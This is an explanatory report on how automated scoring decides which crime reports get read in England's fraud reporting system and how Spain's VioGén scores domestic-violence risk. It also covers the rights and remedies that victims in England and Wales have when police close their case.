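The reviewer looked for leads, sometimes asked banks for more information, and decided whether to send the network to a police force. It typically went to the force where the suspect seemed to be, which could be far from the victim. That force then decided whether to investigate.

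Know Fraud also rescored old reports as new ones arrived. If a man reported losing £80 to an online seller and four more people later named the same bank account, his report could cross the threshold months after he had sent it. It made sense to score networks of reports as well as single ones, because five small losses might give detectives enough to work with when one might not. But rescoring did not help a victim whose fraudster had cheated nobody else.

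### How many reports no reviewer saw

Scholes followed the crime reports that Action Fraud received between April and September 2013, its first six months as the national centre. She gives the share that survived each stage, from which one can work out approximate numbers:

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Crime reports received | – | 115,991 |
| Reached a crime reviewer | 44% | 51,000 |
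| Sent to a police force or other agency | 41% | 20,900 |
| Came back with an outcome, such as a charge or caution | 16% | 3,300 |

The automatic sorting stopped about 65,000 reports, or 56% of the total, before a reviewer saw them. Reviewers then rejected about 30,000 of the rest, less than half as many.

The last row is the least reliable. About half of all forces did not yet report their results regularly, and agencies such as Trading Standards, which received more than 2,000 cases, had no way to report theirs. In the table, outcomes are nearly 3% of all reports, while Scholes gives an overall rate of about 2%. Her rate compares the outcomes and crimes recorded in the same six months, even if the outcomes belonged to older crimes. By 2014/15 the rate had risen to about 5%, largely, she thinks, because forces kept better records.

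The table also leaves out people who contacted Action Fraud without making a crime report. Only around 30% of the roughly 379,000 contacts in those six months became crime reports. Staff directed nearly half of the callers and website users elsewhere.

Many of the 65,000 reported frauds were surely unsolvable, because fraudsters often work from abroad under false names and some victims know nothing about who defrauded them. But reviewers told Scholes that the matrix also rejected "good" crimes that they could have developed and sent to a force. The number of these is unknown, as it is for the closed burglaries.

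### A bank account number in the wrong box

Suppose a woman pays £900 for a second-hand piano that never arrives. She types the seller's account number, sort code and mobile number into the free-text box and leaves the fields for the suspect's bank details and telephone number empty. Anyone reading her report would notice three leads. But the matrix gave points only for details entered in the dedicated fields, so her report would get the same score as one from a victim who knew nothing about the seller.

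Scholes found this kind of mistake in about 5% of a sample of 3,140 reports. If the share was the same nationally, it affected about 5,800 of the 115,991 reports. She could not calculate how many of those would have crossed the threshold without the mistake, because the matrix was too complex and the data were too poor.

Mistakes elsewhere on the form could stop a report from reaching a reviewer by the other route. Some victims described losing money but did not tick the box for a loss. Others could not tell which category their fraud belonged to and chose "any other fraud", so the software could miss a type of crime the manual-review criteria covered. Victims who reported online could tick a box to say they felt vulnerable, but in 2013 that did not lead to a review. The same person might have got help by telephone if the call handler had recognised the vulnerability and alerted the local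 force.

Victims could not correct such mistakes, because they could add information later only as free text, which left the score unchanged. A call handler who advised an unprepared victim to find her bank statements and call back risked failing an audit of the call, so handlers had to take nearly empty reports. In October 2018 City of London Police introduced a new form that encouraged victims to complete every field and explained how blank fields would limit an investigation.

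### How well the matrix chose

Reviewers sent on 56% of the cases that reached them because of a high score, but only 5% of those that came through the manual-review criteria. The manual-review cases made up 60% of their work and the high-scoring cases 25%; Scholes could not trace how the rest had reached them. She concluded that the matrix was far better than the manual-review criteria at finding promising cases, and that reviewers were spending considerable time on cases they would not send on.

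The contrast is probably exaggerated. Even if reviewers had sent on every case whose route was unknown, these percentages would give a total of only 32%, compared with 41% in the national figures. The make-up of the sample may explain much of the gap. Scholes added 605 cyber-dependent crimes to have enough to analyse. Almost all crimes of this type went to manual review, and reviewers sent on fewer than 1% of them. Reviewers also left no record of their decision in 56% of the cases that reached them, so her count may miss some that they sent on.

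The 56% success rate measures only whether reviewers thought a case worth sending, not whether police solved it. Reviewers knew the scores and considered them a fair guide, which may have influenced their choices. Scholes tried to weigh each fact against police results, as Kent's researchers had, but found the data too poor to publish the strength of any effect. Her results did suggest that some details in the matrix, such as a suspect's email address, were associated with a lower chance of an outcome once a force had the case.

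A better test would have been to give reviewers a random sample of low-scoring reports, similar to the random check of Kent's tool. HMICFRS's inspectors examined 101 cases that the bureau had closed in late 2017, but a reviewer had already assessed all of them.

The bureau was poorly equipped to run such a test. When Scholes asked for the scoring matrix, the copy the bureau got from its contractor was out of date, and the contractor had to extract the current rules from the running system. The contractor also charged the bureau for some of the bureau's own data. The bureau was responsible for tens of thousands of closures but had no accurate written copy of the rules behind them.

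### Thresholds that moved with the workload

Staff could change which reports they read without changing the software. In 2014 the reviewers on one desk were so worried about missing good cases that they decided to examine every report with a score of zero or more, and they soon had a considerable backlog.

By 2018 the bureau had moved in the opposite direction and was leaving unread some reports that the software had selected for review, because it had too few people to read them. HMICFRS, whose inspectors visited between March and July of that year, found delays of up to three months in reviewing cases. The bureau could not alter the threshold in Know Fraud, so it set a higher one by hand, and reviewers took no action on cases that passed the software's threshold but not the higher one.

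It had 24 reviewers for about 7,000 reports a month, or 291 each. Some took less than 20 minutes to review, while others needed more than two months of enquiries. Even at 20 minutes each, a reviewer's monthly share would have taken 97 hours.

Funding for staff had stayed flat while the number of reports grew. According to HMICFRS, Action Fraud passed on about 220,000 crime reports in 2015/16 and about 270,000 in 2017/18, but reviewers examined only around 120,000 each year. The number of unreviewed reports therefore rose from roughly 100,000 to 150,000, matching the increase in total reports.

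A reviewer's approval did not guarantee an investigation either. Of the 11 forces that HMICFRS inspected, four gave at least 90% of the bureau's cases to an investigator, but one gave only 10%. In a single month, that force closed 96% of them. Inspectors examined some of these cases and found good evidence in most and an identified suspect in a few. A member of staff told them, "If there is an excuse not to investigate it, we will use it." People had read these reports before closing them, so requiring someone to read every report would have fixed only part of the problem. Forces short of detectives would still have looked for reasons not to investigate.

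### What City of London Police conceded in 2019

In 2019 the consumer organisation Which? asked Commander Karen Baxter of City of London Police, the national co-ordinator for economic crime, whether a report could pass through the system without a human seeing it. According to Which?'s *scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, she was not sure, but thought that staff eventually looked at the "vast majority" of reports left over from the first sorting.

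Which? then asked the force whether it could guarantee that someone read every report. The force replied that "a minority of cases" clearly could not be progressed, "and those may not be reviewed by a person". It gave the example of a report without viable lines of enquiry, such as details of the suspect or a bank account.

The force did not say how large this minority was. A year earlier, about 56% of reports had gone unread. The force had since begun to introduce a new version of Know Fraud, designed to identify more cases for investigation, so the share may have fallen. But in its example, the force assumed that a report without details in the right fields has no leads, and Scholes had already found reports with those details in the free text.

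Baxter defended the scoring by saying that, with 800,000 contacts a year, "we'd simply not be able to go through every ...". She also argued that if staff read every report first, they would be slow to find the urgent ones, such as a fraud still in progress. That is a strong reason for letting software decide which reports people read first, but it does not justify leaving the others unread.

The argument that there was too much to read is weaker than it sounds, because most contacts are not crime reports. Reading 270,000 reports at 20 minutes each would take 90,000 hours a year, the work of about 55 full-time staff. The bureau had fewer than half that many, and they also had longer enquiries to make. Baxter was right that her staff could not read everything, but this was because the bureau's budget did not cover enough staff.

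Her colleague Paul Carroll, the bureau's head of fraud, told Which? that the score also reflected how fast a network was growing and how vulnerable the victim was. A separate search picked out words linked to suicide, mental health or terrorism. After The Times reported that the computer turned down cases below £100,000, Carroll denied that anything automatically separated out losses above that sum. According to Scholes, a loss of that size guaranteed a review, but victims who had lost less could still get one if their score was high enough. Her data were six years old when Carroll spoke, so the bureau may have dropped the criterion by then.

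### A rejected case that led to an arrest

Which? also described a case that the system appears to have got wrong. In 2018 a retired police officer was helping a force in southern England to support fraud victims. The officer telephoned someone on the force's monthly list of local victims. Thousands of pounds had repeatedly disappeared from the victim's bank account while the victim was away from home. The officer suspected someone close to the victim who could get into the house. Some of the payments had been made in local shops, where CCTV might show who had used the card.

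An inspector at the force followed up on the report and learned that it had not progressed because it did not meet the threshold. The retired officer encouraged the victim to report the fraud again, this time to the local force, and police arrested the person he suspected.

Which? could not find out why the software had rejected the case. Perhaps the matrix gave more weight to the traces a distant stranger leaves, such as a bank account or telephone number, than to the leads in this case, which were the shops and the timing. Scholes had suggested that reviewers see every case in which the victim knew the offender, which would have required a new question on the form. This change might not have helped this victim, who had apparently not suspected anyone.

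An arrest does not prove guilt, and one case cannot establish how often the matrix failed. This case became known only because someone with police training phoned a victim whose report had already failed.

### The letter and the missing reader

The bureau sent victims one of two letters. In the first, it said it had found lines of enquiry and passed the case to a named force. In the second, it said there would be no further action for the time being and their details would stay on the database. Which? reported that victims often waited months to learn that there was no viable "line of enquiry".

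That explanation is accurate if a reviewer looked for leads and found none. If the report never got past the matrix, the explanation meant only that the form did not have enough of the right details in the right fields. The woman who never received her piano would have been told that her report contained no leads, although it contained three. If she had known that nobody had read it, she could have resubmitted it with the account number in the correct field or gone to her local police.

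The official record also did not distinguish cases that a reviewer rejected from cases closed because of a low score. Since April 2014 police have recorded both as outcome 19, which means that "the assessment process at the NFIB" (the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau) found too few lines of enquiry. This code is at least more informative than the one for an unsolved burglary, because it shows that no force received the case to investigate.

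Victims could not get news of their report by telephoning Action Fraud, because its staff had no access to Know Fraud. Until October 2018 they had to email a small team that the website advertised as the contact for complaints. The new system then let victims open an account and follow their report. HMICFRS also recommended that, by the end of September 2019, police should be explaining to victims, promptly after they reported a fraud, how the bureau would assess it. The Victims' Code already entitled victims to an explanation of any decision not to investigate.

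### Reports held in quarantine

Some reports went unread because of a fault. Computer Weekly's *Know Fraud database became backlog dump* describes the findings of a separate HMICFRS inspection on cyber crime, published in October 2019. In July 2019, Know Fraud was holding up to 6,500 fraud and cyber crime cases in quarantine as possible security risks. A City of London Police spokesperson said a system update had removed or disabled some rules, causing the system to reject many reports.

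The 6,500 cases amount to about nine days of reports at the 2017/18 rate. These victims may have filled in every field correctly, but their reports could not be investigated while the system held them. The inspectors told the force to explain to the Home Office immediately how it would deal with the backlog and prevent another. The spokesperson said staff were monitoring quarantined reports to prioritise vulnerable victims.

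### What changed with Report Fraud

In 2022 Parliament's Justice Committee judged Action Fraud unfit for purpose, and the Home Office paid for a replacement. City of London Police introduced Report Fraud on 4 December 2025 and fully launched it in January 2026. The new service has its own contact centre and online form. The Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud* (2025) says that a new National Crime Analysis Service, or N-CAS, has replaced the old system for analysing reports, and that all police forces will have access to it. Investigators had complained to HMICFRS in 2018 that they could not look at Know Fraud. If their forces give them time, local officers with access to N-CAS could in principle find cases that the national service had passed over.

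Victims now hear much sooner. City of London Police says that between January and June 2026 more than 180,000 of them were told the outcome of their report, why police had closed the case and how to prevent that type of crime. It says the average time to review a report, decide whether to send it to a police force and update the victim fell from 37 days to five. If these self-reported figures are right, a victim whose case is closed can go to her bank or local police while shops may still have their CCTV recordings.

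It is harder to tell whether more cases reach an investigator. *Report Fraud*, Cavaglieri's article for Which?, gives figures for the year to March 2025, before the change. Police forces received 50,715 fraud offences to investigate, or 4% of those recorded, and 5,530 led to a charge or summons. The 4% makes the old system look worse than it was, because most of the recorded offences came from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance. Action Fraud's own reports numbered about 302,000 in the year to June 2025. The offences sent to forces equal roughly 17% of that number, compared with 19% in 2013/14 and 27% the year after.

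It is unclear whether software can still close a report that no one has read. City of London Police refers to the time taken for "report review" but does not say whether a person carries out every review, or whether N-CAS uses a threshold. The volume suggests that people cannot be spending long on most reports. The 24 reviewers of 2018 would have had about eight minutes per report to deal with 180,000 in six months. This does not prove that software closes any reports alone, because the force may have more staff now and one review can settle a network of reports. But a victim can now be told within days why her report was closed and still not know whether anyone read it.

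## What crime victims in England and Wales are owed when a case is closed

The woman with the forced back door can question the closure of her case in several ways, but most of them suit victims whose cases got further than hers. Suppose a neighbour saw a van outside her house and gave the visiting officer part of its number plate. The officer wrote this in his notes but left the witness field blank. The software recommended closing the case, nobody objected, and the force wrote to tell her there was "no viable line of enquiry". She doesn't know about the blank field or the software, and she assumes someone checked the van.

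### The Victims' Code in late 2026

The Victims' Code entitles victims to an explanation and sets minimum standards of service for the police, prosecutors, courts and other criminal justice bodies. The current text is the Ministry of Justice's *Code of Practice for Victims of Crime in England and Wales* (2020). A statutory order, *The Domestic Violence, Crime and Victims Act 2004 (Victims’ Code of Practice)* (2020), brought it into operation on 1 April 2021.

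The *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to replace the current Victims' Code with one that reflects four principles, one of which is that victims need to be able to challenge decisions that directly affect them. Ministers published a *Draft new Victims' Code* (2026) in February 2026. According to the consultation paper, *A new Victims' Code* (2026), the new code would come into force after ministers had responded to comments and laid a final text before Parliament.

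That had apparently not happened by late November. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, argued in *Victims' rights should be delivered right now* that victims should not have to wait for "the next version" of the Code. Katie Kempen, who runs the charity Victim Support, complained that the law meant to enforce victims' rights was "still gathering dust" (So, 2026, *Most UK crime victims don't know Victims' Code rights*).

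### What police must explain, and by when

If police decide not to investigate a crime, they must explain the decision to the victim within five working days and offer a referral to a support service. The Bedfordshire PCC's *Right 6 To be provided with information about the investigation and prosecution* reproduces this rule, and the draft repeats it word for word.

The limit is one working day for victims with "Enhanced Rights". These include children, victims of the most serious crimes, people whose disability or fear would affect their evidence, and people targeted repeatedly. A household burgled for the second time might qualify. HMICFRS inspectors cited figures in their 2022 report on burglary and robbery showing that 30% of domestic burglaries are against people who have suffered the crime more than once within 12 months. They also found that some forces were failing to recognise repeat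 victims, so the victim might have to point out the earlier burglary.

The five days run from the decision, not the crime. Her letter came 18 days after the force recorded the burglary, and she can't tell whether it was late without knowing the date of the decision. If the force made its decision in the second week, the letter may have been on time, but if someone accepted the software's recommendation on the third day, it was late.

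A force might also deny that the five-day rule applied to her. Police record a case like hers as "investigation complete", so the force could argue that the officer's visit was an investigation and that it never decided not to investigate. The draft's other deadlines for police updates would not help her, because they start when police arrest, interview, release or charge a suspect, or decide not to charge one. The draft's general line that reasons for decisions "should be explained" has no time limit.

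The policing minister, Nick Hurd, took a broader view in his November 2018 article. He wanted forces to tell victims about closures at every stage, including those late in an investigation that end without a charge, as Root reported. On his view, victims should be told whether or not the officer's visit counts as an investigation. But a minister's article does not bind a chief constable, and Hurd did not ask forces to tell victims when software had influenced the decision.

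The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces could not cope with the basic demands on them. It agreed that forces should be clear with the public about their priorities, including the "difficult decisions" about which crimes were solvable. The woman would learn from such a statement that her force closes some burglaries early, but not why it closed hers.

### Whether "no viable line of enquiry" is an explanation

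Neither version of the Code defines an explanation. The current version requires police to use simple and accessible language, and "no viable line of enquiry" arguably meets that standard. The phrase is a fair account of the decision if someone considered what police could do next and found nothing worth trying.

"No viable line of enquiry" is a poor explanation for a decision based on a score, because the software estimates the chance of success instead of looking for lines of enquiry. In Kent, a minor assault just below the threshold had roughly a one-in-eight chance of detection at 2016 rates, so a force that gave the victim this explanation would have overstated what it knew. In the burgled woman's case the explanation is wrong, because nobody has tried to trace the van. The fraud bureau's closing letter had the same weakness when no reviewer had looked for leads.

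An accurate reason for closing a case can still leave out something the victim would want to know. In 71% of the burglary reports that HMICFRS examined, police staff gave no advice during the first call on preserving the crime scene. If a victim then sweeps up the broken glass and wipes the door handle before the officer arrives, the force can truthfully tell her that it found no forensic evidence, without telling her that advice during the call might have saved some.

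The Code lets police withhold information that could harm someone, damage an investigation or court case, or threaten national security. The draft would also let them withhold their reason for doing so. A force could perhaps use this exception to keep its current threshold secret, if it feared that burglars would learn which burglaries it was unlikely to investigate. It would struggle to justify hiding that it uses a scoring tool at all, since Kent published its entire formula.

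If the force breaks the Code, the woman cannot sue it for that alone. Under the 2004 Act behind the current Code, a court can take the breach into account only in a case she brings on other grounds.

### How often victims hear why

In a 2022 report, HMICFRS inspectors judged forces' compliance with the Code inadequate in 46% of the burglary, robbery and theft investigations they examined. That figure covers all of a force's duties to victims, so some of those victims may have received a proper explanation but not something else they were owed, such as a needs assessment.

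Victim Support's *Joint letter to Minister Atkinson* (2026) reports that, in a 2023 survey, 42% of victims did not receive both news of a decision not to investigate or prosecute and an explanation within five working days. The figure does not separate victims whom police told late from those who heard nothing, or early closures from decisions about known suspects.

The Victims' Commissioner's *Victim Survey 2026*, which drew on the experiences of more than 6,000 victims, found that 46% were dissatisfied with how the police communicated with them and only 14% were aware of their rights under the Code. Victims who don't know about the five-day rule are unlikely to complain when police break it.

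None of these figures separates out cases that police closed on a software recommendation. The commissioner, Claire Waxman, has a legal duty to keep the Code under review, and a bill then before Parliament was to give her powers to scrutinise compliance. But she warned in *The Victims Commissioner for England and Wales response to the Victims Code* (2026) that this would be "unenforceable" without a national system for collecting data.

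### A right to review that begins with an interview

The police Victims' Right to Review would suit the woman well if she could use it. A victim who qualifies can ask the police to reconsider a decision not to prosecute and doesn't have to give a reason. Under Surrey Police's *Police Victim Right to Review Policy*, which follows national guidance, the victim has three months to apply. An officer at least one rank above the original decision-maker, or a staff member of equivalent standing, then considers the case afresh instead of asking whether the first decision was reasonable. The force should normally reply within 30 working days. A victim could succeed without knowing how the police reached their decision, because the reviewer has to read the file.

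But the right applies only if police have identified a suspect and interviewed that person under caution. Surrey's policy defines an interview as putting the allegation to the suspect in some detail, so a few questions during a stop and search would not count. Avon and Somerset Police's *Victims’ Right to Review* also rules out reviews of "decisions not to continue with enquiries". The scheme therefore excludes all of the roughly 1.8 million offences that forces closed in the year to March 2026 because they had identified no suspect.

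Naming a suspect would not be enough to give a victim the right to a review. In Kent, a case could still score below the threshold if the victim named his attacker but was too frightened to support a prosecution. If the force closed the case before anyone interviewed the attacker, the victim would have no right to a review. Police use solvability tools before most interviews take place, so the closures these tools recommend will rarely qualify for review.

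There is a practical argument for this limit. After police interview a suspect, a reviewer has evidence about a particular person and can apply the same legal test that prosecutors use. Without a suspect, the reviewer would be repeating the sorting that the force adopted software to speed up, potentially in a huge number of cases. This is a good reason not to promise every burglary victim a full review by a senior officer, but a weaker one for refusing a five-minute check that someone entered the facts correctly, which is all the woman needs.

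Recent reforms have extended review rights at the prosecution stage. From 13 July 2026, victims of rape and serious sexual offences throughout England and Wales can have a second prosecutor look at their case before the Crown Prosecution Service finally drops it. Two cases continued as a result of the pilot, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Solicitor General announces national rollout of Early Victims’ Right to Review scheme* (2026). The draft Code does not change the limits of the police scheme. Victims whose cases fall outside that scheme can make a complaint, so for the woman, the new statutory principle that victims should be able to challenge decisions may amount to little more than being able to complain.

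### Telling the force, and complaining to it

The woman's quickest remedy is to phone the force and ask about the van. Police can reopen a closed case when they get new information. She can call without having heard of the software, but she needs to realise that nobody has followed up what the neighbour saw, and the letter gives her the impression that somebody has.

If the call doesn't resolve the matter, she can complain to the force, for example that it never properly explained its decision, which would breach the Code. If she is not satisfied with the force's answer, she can take the complaint to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. According to *Circular 2025/01* (2025), the government intends the 2024 Act to make such complaints easier.

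Her other complaint is that the force should have investigated. That complaint goes through the police complaints system, and she can ask the local police and crime commissioner or the Independent Office for Police Conduct, depending on the case, to review the outcome. The reviewer considers whether the force handled the complaint reasonably and proportionately, and can recommend that the force take further action, but does not take over the burglary investigation.

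A complaint is free and needs no legal knowledge. It works best when the victim can identify a specific omission, such as "nobody rang my neighbour". If she can only object that the police gave up too soon, the force can answer that staff followed its policy on solvability, which may be true even if they entered the wrong facts into the software.

Police and crime commissioners could also take up the issue for victims in general, since they must hold their chief constables to account. Matthew Scott and Clare Moody, who lead on victims for the commissioners' association, are the commissioners for Kent and for Avon and Somerset. A consultancy built crime-sorting algorithms for both forces. In its November statement, the association called for better compliance with the Code but did not mention software.

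### Asking a judge to intervene

If the police close a case unlawfully, the High Court can quash the decision by judicial review. The Metropolitan Police's *Victims' Right to Review scheme* presents judicial review as the next step for a victim whose police review is unsuccessful. Someone with no right to a police review can still apply to the court, though judges usually expect claimants to try any adequate alternative first, including a complaint.

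Courts give chief constables a lot of freedom over how they use their officers. In *ex parte Blackburn*, a 1968 case about the enforcement of gambling laws, the Court of Appeal accepted this freedom but said it had limits. Lord Denning gave the example of a chief constable who ordered that nobody should be prosecuted for stealing goods worth less than £100. He thought a court could overrule that order.

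A solvability threshold is easier to defend because the force still investigates burglary, giving priority to the cases it is most likely to solve. A judge would probably see this as a choice about resources. A fixed rule that closed every low-value theft without a named suspect would be closer to Denning's example.

The woman would do better to challenge the decision in her own case. She could argue that the force ignored an obviously relevant fact, the van, or that the officer who was supposed to decide merely accepted the software's recommendation. She must know that nobody considered the van to make the first argument, and that the force used software to make the second, which also requires some evidence of what the officer did with the recommendation. Once she starts a claim, the force must be candid with the court about how it made the decision, and a solicitor's letter before then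 may get the same information. But she would have to suspect something before paying a solicitor to write it, and she has at most three months to start a claim.

The court may also find that the force made an error and still refuse her a remedy. Since 2015, judges have normally had to do this if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error. That would defeat many claims about crimes the police had little hope of solving. The partial number plate gives her a better chance, but even if she won, the force would only have to decide again. Few people would risk their money on such a claim over a stolen laptop.

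### The duty to investigate serious violence

Victims of serious violence have a stronger right. John Worboys, a London taxi driver, drugged and sexually assaulted many women passengers. Two of them, whom the courts called DSD and NBV, went to the police in 2003 and 2007. Police arrested Worboys after NBV's report but released him without searching his home, and he went on to attack others. DSD and NBV sued the police under the Human Rights Act and won damages of £22,250 and £19,000.

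The Metropolitan Police appealed as far as the Supreme Court, which ruled for the women in *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018). Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The court held that it also requires police to investigate credible reports of such treatment effectively, even when the offender is a private individual.

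The judges disagreed about which failures breach this duty. The police argued that only structural failures should count, such as defective procedures or training. Lord Hughes agreed with them on that point, but the majority held that serious mistakes in a single investigation could also breach the duty, though minor errors would not. A competent investigation that fails to find the offender does not breach it.

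This won't help the woman, because a burglary of an empty house falls far short of inhuman or degrading treatment. Most of the minor assaults that Kent's tool scored would probably fall short too. The duty would matter if a control-room user misclassified a serious attack as a minor one and the force then closed the case because of its low score. It would matter even more if a badly designed form or threshold caused a tool to regularly screen out serious violence. That structural failure would breach the duty even on Lord Hughes's narrower view.

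A victim would normally have to bring such a claim within a year. She would need to know what the police had failed to do, but not necessarily why. If a force closed a report of rape without making enquiries, she could rely on that failure whether software or a careless sergeant made the decision. The force would struggle to use the score as a defence, because its duty is to investigate, not to predict whether an investigation would succeed.

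### Finding out whether a force uses the software

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a force whether it scores burglaries, and the force must normally answer within 20 working days. The woman could also ask how many reports the software recommended closing and how many of them staff kept open. But she has to word the request carefully, because a force can refuse one that would cost more than £450 to answer, as Norfolk did when someone asked about its burglary trial. A complaint to the Information Commissioner could easily take longer than the three months she has to apply for judicial review.

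Freedom of information law covers how the police force works in general. The victim would need to use data-protection law to obtain her own score and the answers it was based on.

If the police published this information in advance, a victim would not have to request it. The government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for this purpose. Public bodies use its form to describe what an algorithmic tool does, why they use it, what data it uses, how its output affects decisions and who is responsible. In 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments and certain national agencies that deal directly with the public. The requirement does not cover local police forces, but they can publish records voluntarily, as the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces did for a tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse.

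A House of Lords committee recommended a compulsory register of police algorithms in 2022, but the government did not adopt the idea. Public pressure has partly made up for the lack of a register where tools score suspects and offenders. Grace describes how an Amnesty International report led to a review of the Metropolitan Police's gangs database. He also describes how Durham's force removed postcode data from its reoffending model after the campaign group Big Brother Watch criticised it, although accounts differ on why the force did so. Victims whose cases are closed early are less likely to organise in this way, since most do not know that software scored their cases.

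The woman could learn from a published record that her force scored burglaries and which facts it used, though not what had gone wrong with her report. If she saw that the facts included whether there was a witness, she would know to ask what the officer had entered.

### Whether the reasons have to mention the software

A police force could reply that it can give adequate reasons without describing its tools. An officer who closes a case after using a paper checklist does not send the victim the checklist, and few victims would want an explanation of logistic regression. Where the law requires reasons, English courts accept brief ones, as long as the reader can understand why the decision-maker reached that conclusion and how they resolved the important issues.

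There is a lot in this. The woman's most urgent need is to correct a mistake, and a letter could help her do that without mentioning software:

> We closed your case because we have no named suspect, no witness, no CCTV and no forensic evidence. Please call us if any of this is wrong.

She would see "no witness" and pick up the phone. A letter that mentioned an algorithm but listed none of these facts would disclose more about the technology but help her less. Listing the facts would also take little work, because a database like Kent's already holds the answers staff entered.

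But the force's argument holds only if the facts in the letter are the reasons for the decision. If the software recommended closing the case because of the case's score and an officer accepted that without looking at the file, the letter leaves out how the force decided. The woman could correct the facts, but she would not know that no officer had exercised judgment, which might give her grounds to object, or that the same facts could have led to an investigation if managers had set a lower threshold.

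The force could cover this with one more sentence, but only if a sergeant had read the file: "A computer program recommended closing your case, and a sergeant read the file and agreed."

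## VioGén: Spain's risk score for women who report violence

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, the police must tell her what risk level their software has given her and which facts most affected it. A burglary victim in England has no such right when police close the case because of a score. But the woman in Spain has far more to lose if her score is wrong, because the score determines how much protection she gets from a man who may attack her again.

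The software is part of VioGén, a national system for tracking cases of gender violence that the Interior Ministry launched in July 2007. Police use it for violence by men against current or former wives and girlfriends, everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million risk assessments and handled the cases of some 831,500 women through VioGén, according to its current rulebook, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

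### From the questionnaire to a level of protection

An officer, never the woman, fills in the first questionnaire, known as the VPR. Officers should check her account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and the man she reported. They must assess her risk before she leaves the station, then have up to 72 hours to improve their answers.

VioGén had 35 risk indicators when Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The software adds up fixed weights for the indicators that are present. In an earlier version, a total of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk ("no apreciado"), up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything above that extreme. If nobody established that an indicator was present, it added nothing, so a missed question could leave a woman's score just below a threshold.

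According to Eticas, the developers chose these thresholds to miss few cases at the lowest threshold, put most serious cases at medium or above, and keep the size of the groups in proportion to the resources for protecting them. As with the burglary threshold, the level partly reflects how many officers are available.

Since 2025 there have been four levels. Each brings compulsory police measures on top of those for the levels below it:

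| Level | Main police measures | Next routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact number, safety advice, referral to support services, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Face-to-face interview, occasional checks at her home, work and children's school, escort to court if she may be in danger | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request to prosecutors for a tracking device | Within 7 days |
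| Extreme | Constant protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

Officers use a second questionnaire, the VPER, for these reassessments. If the risk is medium or higher, they must complete the first reassessment within 15 days of the original assessment. After a new complaint or a breach of a court order, they use the VPR again.

Since 2019 the software has also checked for combinations of facts associated with homicide. When it finds one, it marks the case as of "special relevance" and adds a notice to the police file recommending that the court order an expert forensic assessment, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025).

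### How a case becomes inactive

When a case becomes inactive, police stop monitoring it directly. This is VioGén's closest equivalent to closing a crime report, though a new complaint reopens the case.

Police normally need a low score to stop supervising a case, but the score alone is not enough. There must be no court measures in force, and the officer must judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. Police must also have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her after the court declined to order protection. If her risk was medium or higher at any time in the previous three months, police must supervise the case for at least another three months and try to interview her before they stop.

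Police can also make a case inactive at any risk level if, for example, the man is in prison or they have been unable to find the woman for three months. At low or medium risk they can do so if she repeatedly refuses protection and has no court order. They must first ask why she is refusing, since she may be afraid of him or depend on his money.

The score matters more when police consider reopening these exceptional cases. Suppose a man moves abroad, police make the case inactive, and he later returns. If no court measures are in force, police reopen the case only if the new assessment is medium or higher. An officer who thought a low result was wrong would have to raise the risk level to restore protection.

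### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

Officers can raise the risk level if they think the woman needs better protection and have evidence the questionnaire does not capture, but they cannot lower it. The same rule applied at the time of Eticas' audit. An officer who thinks a score is too high can only correct a wrong answer on the form or wait for the next reassessment.

This is a sensible way to limit the worst mistakes. Officers can use the override to increase the protection the software recommends but not to reduce it, even if they disbelieve the woman. This restriction does not help if an officer's disbelief has already affected the answers on the form.

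Officers reportedly leave about 95% of scores unchanged. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who also contributed to the Interior Ministry's book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas. Ten years later, officials gave much the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation Malaysia's The Star published as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

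The 95% of scores left unchanged includes any that officers thought too high but had no power to lower, so it does not measure how often they agreed with the score. Officers may also influence the score before it is calculated. An officer who fears for a woman might mark a doubtful threat as present, which could raise the risk level without appearing in the override rate.

There are some signs that officers defer to VioGén's score, though a low override rate does not prove it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reported that few officers had training in gender violence and that some of those without it relied blindly on the result. Eticas cites an observation that officers followed the software more readily when the pandemic increased their workload. Experiments can test for deference more directly. For VioGén itself, the most useful evidence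 would be which scores officers raised and how often women suffered further violence after officers left their scores unchanged.

### What the Eticas audit could measure

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas therefore worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse.

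An interviewer spoke to 31 women who had gone through VioGén, and seven lawyers answered a questionnaire. More than 80% of the women described problems with the police questionnaire. Many had answered it while in shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Eticas acknowledges that a sample this small, recruited mainly through one support network, cannot represent all the women in the system. The interviews are still good evidence of how mistakes can enter the police questionnaire.

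The statistical part of the audit is weaker. In a public judicial record of women killed by partners or former partners, Eticas found 126 between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported the man in a region that used VioGén. It counted 71 of them as the system's "false negatives" because they had no protection order, and the other 55 as women whose protection had been insufficient.

But judges decide whether to grant protection orders, and the record did not include VioGén scores. A woman whom the software had rated at high risk would count as a false negative if a judge refused her an order, and a woman with a negligible score would count as correctly identified if a judge granted her one. The 71 deaths therefore show a failure to protect women who had asked for help, but not how often the score was wrong.

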